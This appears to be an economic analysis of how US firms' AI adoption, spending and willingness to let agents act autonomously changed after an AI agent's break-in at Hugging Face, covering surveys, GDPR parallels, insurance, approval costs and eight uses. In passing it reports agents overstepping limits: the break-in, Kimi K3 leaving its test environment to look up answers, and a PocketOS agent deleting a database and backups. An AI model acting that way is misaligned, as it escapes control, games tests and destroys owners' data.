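American companies kept buying AI after the break-in at Hugging Face, and the largest developers' revenue kept growing, but some companies became less willing to let agents act alone. Most adoption figures count any use of AI, so they barely change when a company adds an approval step to an agent or switches the agent off and keeps its chatbot.

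### Adoption before and after July

The US government regularly asks a representative sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share that had between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. A government working paper described by TechInformed (2026) puts it at just over 21% for the second quarter. These figures predate the break-in, so they are only a baseline.

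Firms' forecasts of their own AI use could still help show whether an AI incident had slowed adoption. In spring 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and these forecasts have become fairly accurate. At the end of 2025, a little over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. If the share using AI in November 2026 turned out to be well below 20%, something had probably held firms back, although a weak economy could do that as easily as an AI incident.

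Small changes in measured AI use mean little. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated in late 2025 that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, months before any agent broke into Hugging Face. That estimate also used an older survey question. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau changed the wording in November 2025, from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. Estimates depend just as much on whether firms are weighted by size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but weighting firms by employment raised the figure to 32%.

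McKinsey's survey also describes AI use before the break-in. Although McKinsey published it on 25 August, it collected the answers between 4 May and 8 June, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function.

The best figures for the following months come from Ramp, which issues corporate cards and tracks payments by more than 85,000 American businesses. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that 55.9% of these businesses paid for AI in September. The share rose by 0.4 percentage points in August and 0.6 in September. Ramp thinks growth in new customers has slowed a lot, mainly because more than half of businesses already pay for AI.

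Businesses pay for much of their AI by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. According to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), a blog post about Ramp's data, token spending jumped 42% in July and then grew only 1.5% across August and September. The stall began just after OpenAI's announcement, but the break-in doesn't appear to have made companies use less AI. Ramp attributes the stall mainly to falling prices, and companies kept using more tokens. In October, spending rose 1.65% while the average price fell 21%, which implies that companies used about 29% more tokens (1.0165 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.29).

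The developers' revenue doesn't show a slowdown either. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion between July and September, 47% more than in the previous quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI says its annualised revenue grew more than 70% in the same quarter. Anthropic's annualised revenue later reached $81 billion, although the company warns of slower growth in its filing (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, 2026).

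### What the totals hide

A sharp fall in the use of agents might not show up in any of these numbers. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners in August, after the break-in, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86% of those users used chatbots and only 18% used agents, which means about 15% of the whole sample used agents. If half of those agent users had given up their agents in July, most would presumably have kept a chatbot, and the share of owners using AI would hardly have changed.

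Revenue also hides delays, because a few firms account for most of it. On Ramp's platform, 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If the other 99% became nervous and cut their spending by a quarter, the total would fall by 5%, and an increase of just over 6% by the top 1% would offset the drop.

Ramp's researchers have looked for agents directly. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) and the economist Ara Kharazian reason that agents working around the clock would spread token use more evenly over the week. Instead, Sunday's share of token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card payments. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

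That conclusion may be too strong. Something besides agents must affect Sunday's share of use. If agents worked equally on all seven days, Sunday would get 14.3% of their use. If all other use followed card payments, at 6.5%, agents would have accounted for about 42% of use in late 2025 and none by the following summer, which is implausible. Perhaps start-up programmers who work at weekends made up more of the early users. An agent that someone starts on Tuesday morning and ignores until lunch would also count as office-hours use. The data are good evidence against large numbers of agents running all weekend, but little evidence of how closely people watch agents on weekdays.

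### Second thoughts about autonomy

Surveys that ask about autonomy are more relevant, and one found a sudden change. The technology publication VentureBeat asked people at organisations with agents whether they let agents change live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share answering yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

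The two surveys had different, self-selected respondents, and the August one had only 140. More of them were senior buyers than in July, but among those buyers the fall was even steeper, from 88% to 61%. Plumb says the data don't establish a cause. The break-in is an obvious candidate, but so is ordinary disappointment with AI. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers. The share who expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability also hardly changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August. Companies that had decided to keep people in charge would presumably have planned to spend more on human review.

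Other surveys suggest that companies were giving agents more freedom. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,100 IT and security managers surveyed said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. In a survey of 3,600 managers at large companies, more than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. But Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) notes that these managers were describing what they believed their teams were running.

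The surveys may all be right, because a comparison with the previous year would miss a brief retreat in August. Companies seem to have loosened their controls over the year as a whole, though some probably became more careful towards the end of the summer. An IBM survey of 3,221 executives in Europe and the Gulf in September supports that reading. Four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations had changed their governance in response, according to Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*. Three-quarters of the executives still expected agents to make some decisions by themselves by 2027.

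Many companies had also given their agents little autonomy to begin with. In a survey of 500 large companies from earlier in 2026, almost 60% said that even their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). An incident can do little to slow projects still in the pilot stage, beyond keeping them there.

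### Lessons from European privacy law

None of this measures what a binding rule would do, but economists have studied the effects of one, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It took effect in May 2018 and applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data. It is a useful comparison for a blanket restriction on agents because it covers both small app makers and large banks.

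Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new ones removes some future favourites along with many that would have failed anyway. Using an economic model, they estimate that in the long run the law reduces both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

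That estimate leaves out the value of privacy itself. The app store serves the whole world, so it is hard to find similar apps that the law didn't affect. A clean-up by Google at the same time could also be mistaken for an effect of the GDPR.

The study of investment has a clearer comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared deals for young European technology companies with American ones before and after the GDPR took effect, subtracting one change from the other as in the studies of Italy's ChatGPT block. The number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by about 40%. These results cover only the first few months. American venture investment was also booming in 2018, and the method would wrongly count any purely American boom as damage from the GDPR.

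In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for purposes such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the GDPR took effect, use of these suppliers had fallen by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Both overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, although the change in advertising lasted longer.

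A blanket rule on agents might have effects similar to the GDPR's. Existing users would cut back, then return once they had learned what the rule required, while small developers would find it harder to enter the market. A company with 5,000 lawyers and engineers can absorb the cost of compliance much more easily than a three-person team building a shopping agent. But a rule that a person must approve every action would be considerably more disruptive than the GDPR, which mostly regulates what companies do with data and rarely makes anyone wait between steps of a task.

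### The case that clear rules help

Some people expect rules to speed up adoption. A company that can't tell a safe agent from a dangerous one may refuse both, and a trusted standard would let the makers of safe agents prove that their products are safe. Credit card rules are an example. Since the early 1970s, American law has generally limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, and without that limit fewer people would probably type their card number into an unfamiliar website.

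Companies' explanations partly fit this argument. In the survey of 3,600 managers, 36% named security, governance or regulatory concerns among the biggest barriers to becoming a leader in AI, and 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control it. But managers who want better controls may have in mind software or an internal policy rather than a law. The share who wanted faster authorisation was also 87%.

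Business lobbyists see a danger in restricting AI. *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) presents a U.S. Chamber of Commerce report in which 78% of small businesses using AI say that limiting access to it would slow their growth. This is unsurprising, since few people would say that losing a tool they had chosen would help them. The more useful finding is that six in ten small businesses worry about the costs of privacy and AI laws that differ by state, which supports having one clear rule as much as having none.

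The GDPR was also meant to build trust, which according to its preamble will allow the digital economy to develop. The three studies found no resulting wave of new apps, investment or suppliers, but they mostly measured companies and can't show whether consumers felt safer. A rule's content probably matters more than its clarity. A limit on a customer's losses makes an agent more attractive without slowing it down, whereas a clear approval rule can still make the agent pointless.

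### Insurance and contracts

Even without a new rule, a company may hesitate to use an agent if it alone would have to pay for the agent's mistakes. Insurers were already seeking to limit AI coverage before the break-in. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

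Suppose an agent would save a small online shop $30,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of making a mistake that costs $1 million. Mistakes would cost $10,000 a year on average, so the agent is worth having. An insurer might cover the risk for $15,000 a year, leaving the shop $15,000 better off. Without insurance, a single mistake could bankrupt the shop, so its owner might sensibly refuse the agent despite the average gain. A large bank could absorb the $1 million loss. Policies that exclude AI errors would therefore delay adoption most at small companies. Some insurers see an opportunity in covering these errors, and specialist cover went on sale through Lloyd's of London in 2025.

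Contracts also often make the customer bear the risk. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging their accuracy. That arrangement makes sense for a chatbot, but a customer using an agent may be responsible for a check the customer never had a chance to make.

Other companies have written similar terms:

- JPMorgan's terms hold users responsible for an agent even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it", according to PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*.
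- Vercel's *Updates to legal terms June 2026* (2026) makes customers of the web-hosting company responsible for what third-party tools do in its marketplace.
- Loyal Agents, a project on AI agents that serve their users' interests, reviewed four consumer AI products and found that paying for a subscription made no material difference to who bears the risk.

These clauses mainly make it harder for the customer to recover its losses from the developer. They change less than they seem to, because American law already tends to treat a program as the tool of whoever uses it, as Dickinson Wright explains. In Canada, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a wrong answer from its chatbot in 2024. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, since Ramp hears that they have more bargaining power over price than OpenAI and Anthropic do, but small businesses have to accept the standard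 terms.

A contract can also impose an approval rule. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that Anthropic's new policy, in force since 12 November, requires companies that use Claude for high-risk decisions in health, law or finance to have a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company suspend customers who break the rules. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes an annual revision that mostly clarifies existing rules, so the new policy may not have been a response to the summer's incidents.

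### What approvals cost

How much an approval rule slows an agent depends on how often the agent has to ask. Suppose an agent takes 120 actions in 30 minutes. Each approval takes two minutes of a person's time but adds a 20-minute wait in total, because that person is usually busy with something else. A person would need 240 minutes to do the task alone.

If *f* is the share of actions that need approval, the task takes 30 + 2,400*f* minutes and requires 240*f* minutes of human work.

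| Actions that need approval | Approvals | Time to finish | Human work | Work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 minutes | 0 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 5% | 6 | 150 minutes | 12 minutes | 228 minutes |
| 25% | 30 | 10.5 hours | 60 minutes | 180 minutes |
| All | 120 | 40.5 hours | 240 minutes | 0 minutes |

The blanket rule eliminates the labour saving and extends the task from half an hour to a working week. Under the 5% rule, the agent still saves 95% of the work and finishes an hour and a half sooner than a person would. An employee with eight hours a day for approvals could supervise 40 such tasks under the 5% rule but only two under the blanket rule.

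As approvals increase, the agent loses its advantage in speed long before it stops saving labour. It is faster than a person only up to ten approvals, or about 8% of its actions. With 30 approvals it still saves three hours of work. The delay may be fine for a monthly report but too long for a customer waiting on the phone. The wait gets much longer outside office hours, when an agent that first requests approval at 6 p.m. may not get an answer until 9 a.m.

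Companies can reduce the delay by grouping approvals. If the agent could prepare all six sensitive actions and present them together for approval, the task would take 50 minutes instead of 150. That works only if the later actions don't depend on the results of the earlier ones. A person might also read six similar requests less carefully when they arrive at once.

Checking an agent's work afterwards avoids the wait but requires good records of what it did. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals, of whom only 12.5% could consistently trace everything an agent had done. More than six in ten would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what one agent had done the previous day. Salt Security, whose research team ran the survey, sells products for this problem, so its figures may overstate it.

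### Ranking eight uses

Four questions help predict which uses would wait longest after a major incident: whether the benefit depends on the agent acting unsupervised, whether the damage can be undone, whether a regulator can already stop the use, and whether the agent's work is easy to check. In the table, each answer that suggests a longer wait scores one point and each mixed answer scores half a point. The equal weights are arbitrary and several answers are debatable, so a difference of half a point means little.

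| Use | Benefit depends on acting unsupervised? | Can damage be undone? | Can a regulator already stop it? | Is checking cheap? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Partly | No | Yes | No | 3.5 |
| Unattended security testing | Yes | No | Partly | No | 3.5 |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | 3 |
| Medical decisions | No | No | Yes | Partly | 2.5 |
| Public services | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | 2.5 |
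| Payments | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Customer service | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 1.5 |
| Programming | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 |

#### Infrastructure

Agents that control power grids, water supplies or railways would probably be delayed longest, because a mistake could hurt people and the authorities already have strong powers over these services. An engineer quoted by TechTarget warns that an agent can make a mistake worse by taking further actions. At a waterworks, that could happen before anyone reached the control room.

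An incident would also interrupt little current use, and would mainly postpone projects that were already years away. California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, for example, adopted a generative AI tool to search its documents, not to run the reactor. Anthropic's new policy also requires a qualified person to watch an agent's autonomous physical actions and stop them if necessary, according to Hindustan Times.

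#### Unattended security testing

An agent that looks for security flaws is most useful if it can try thousands of attacks overnight, so stopping for regular approvals would remove much of the benefit. The summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also happened in this kind of work. According to TechTarget, the Chinese company Moonshot AI was affected too, when its model Kimi K3 left its test environment to look up answers.

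Even so, roughly three in ten organisations in the survey of 1,100 managers would let an agent run a security investigation without anyone checking its work. Attackers have AI too, so a company that stops testing its defences isn't necessarily safer. Testing in a sealed environment would probably resume within weeks, as it did at Anthropic. Unattended tests on live networks might wait a year or more, because a mistake there could damage other people's systems.

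#### Automated AI research

The scores rank AI research third for length of wait, but the developers' behaviour suggests a much shorter one. Their own training pauses lasted weeks at most. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express, so stopping the company's agents would now stop much of its work. Only a handful of companies do frontier AI research, and each fears that the others would continue if it stopped.

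Florida's attorney general has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, Dickinson Wright reports. If the court agreed, any delay to new models could depend on how long it took to find a suitable third party.

#### Medical decisions

A rule requiring human approval would remove less of an agent's benefit in medicine than in security testing, because a doctor can use an agent's advice without letting it decide. Hospitals could keep using AI to write notes or suggest a diagnosis. They would wait much longer to let agents make unsupervised decisions, since mistakes may cause permanent harm and regulators can take unsafe products off the market.

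AI systems already make a few medical decisions on their own. Since 2018, American regulators have allowed an AI system to screen patients for diabetic eye disease without a specialist's interpretation. In January 2026, Utah started a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions by itself, after doctors have reviewed the first 250 in each class of drugs. A serious error would probably halt such a pilot at once. The eye test would be easier to defend because it has a long record and a narrow task.

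#### Public services

After an incident, a government could keep using an agent that helps people find the right form, but one that stops someone's housing benefit would be politically hard to defend. The government can repay the money, but it can't easily undo an eviction. It also owns the system and can switch it off the same day, as China's warnings about OpenClaw in state offices illustrate.

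Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which wasn't AI, shows how much harm automated welfare decisions can do. It used automated income calculations to demand repayment from welfare recipients, often wrongly. The government abandoned the method after legal challenges and cancelled or repaid more than A$1.7 billion in debts. Many governments are now more cautious with agents. In January 2026, for instance, Britain chose Anthropic to build an assistant that guides jobseekers through public services but doesn't decide who gets benefits.

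#### Payments

Payments would get new limits quickly, but these limits needn't delay adoption for long. Checking an amount and a recipient takes seconds, and a bank can let small payments through automatically. Card payments are often reversible, although instant transfers may not be.

PYMNTS found that 95% of large financial services firms had widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in their data and technology processes, but that figure doesn't measure how many let agents send money. PromptArmor reports that Robinhood, an American share-trading app, has announced a service that lets customers' agents trade. Many American banks already block agents that customers bring, so those agents would wait longer than the banks' own.

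#### Customer service

Customer service needs agents to work without approval, because customers don't want to wait 20 minutes for each reply. But most mistakes are easy to fix with a refund or an apology, and a manager can check a sample of conversations.

AI spending kept growing through the summer's incidents. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that customer support rose from 0.8% of classified AI spending in June to 13.3% in October. Spending is concentrated enough that a few large customers may account for the jump, but it's hard to reconcile with a general fear of agents. Customer service is also among small companies' four most common uses of AI, according to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026).

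#### Programming

The delay would be shortest for programming, because programmers can run tests, keep old versions and undo most changes, and no regulator has to approve ordinary software. Engineering made up 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify in October.

Live systems are the exception. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the company's database and backups. In VentureBeat's August survey, 32% of organisations with agents already let them make some low-risk changes to live systems without review. A company could quickly withdraw that permission and still let the agent write code.

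### How large the slowdown could be

These placings imply a fairly small effect on current spending. Engineering and customer support, the two uses with the shortest likely wait, made up about 85% of classified spending on Ramp in October. Even if every other use stopped, that spending would fall by only about 15%. Ramp's customers aren't typical of all American businesses, and some of the engineering money may pay for security testing, so the largest possible drop could be more than 15%. A blanket approval rule would also affect engineering and customer support, so the 15% limit wouldn't apply.

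Most of the slowdown would come later, in uses that are still small. Suppose infrastructure, medicine and public services would together have grown from 2% to 10% of today's total spending over the next two years. A two-year delay would remove those 8 percentage points of growth, but no company's revenue would fall, so the loss would be visible only by comparison with a good forecast.

### Delay and cancellation

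A company loses much less by delaying an agent than by cancelling it. If the agent would save €100,000 a year, a six-month delay costs about €50,000, while cancelling it also loses the savings from every later year. The average price of tokens can fall by a fifth in a month, so a company that waits may also pay less when it starts.

Delayed and cancelled adoption look the same at first. A delay later shows up as a dip followed by unusually fast growth, as with the European websites that had gone back to their suppliers by the end of 2018. After a cancellation, the lost use never returns. The halving of new apps after the GDPR looks more like a cancellation, since a start-up that nobody founded in 2018 can't resume in 2019. Uber restarted its self-driving tests after nine months, but Cruise never brought back its driverless taxis.

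Cancelling a product doesn't always stop people from using another for the same purpose. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, but customers got GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks. Similarly, a company that drops one agent after a scandal may buy another from a competitor.

A third outcome, probably more common than either, is that the company keeps the agent but has it prepare work for a person to approve. A hospital might let an agent draft prescriptions for a doctor to sign, then keep that arrangement for ten years because everyone is used to it. The Census Bureau would count that hospital as an AI user the whole time.
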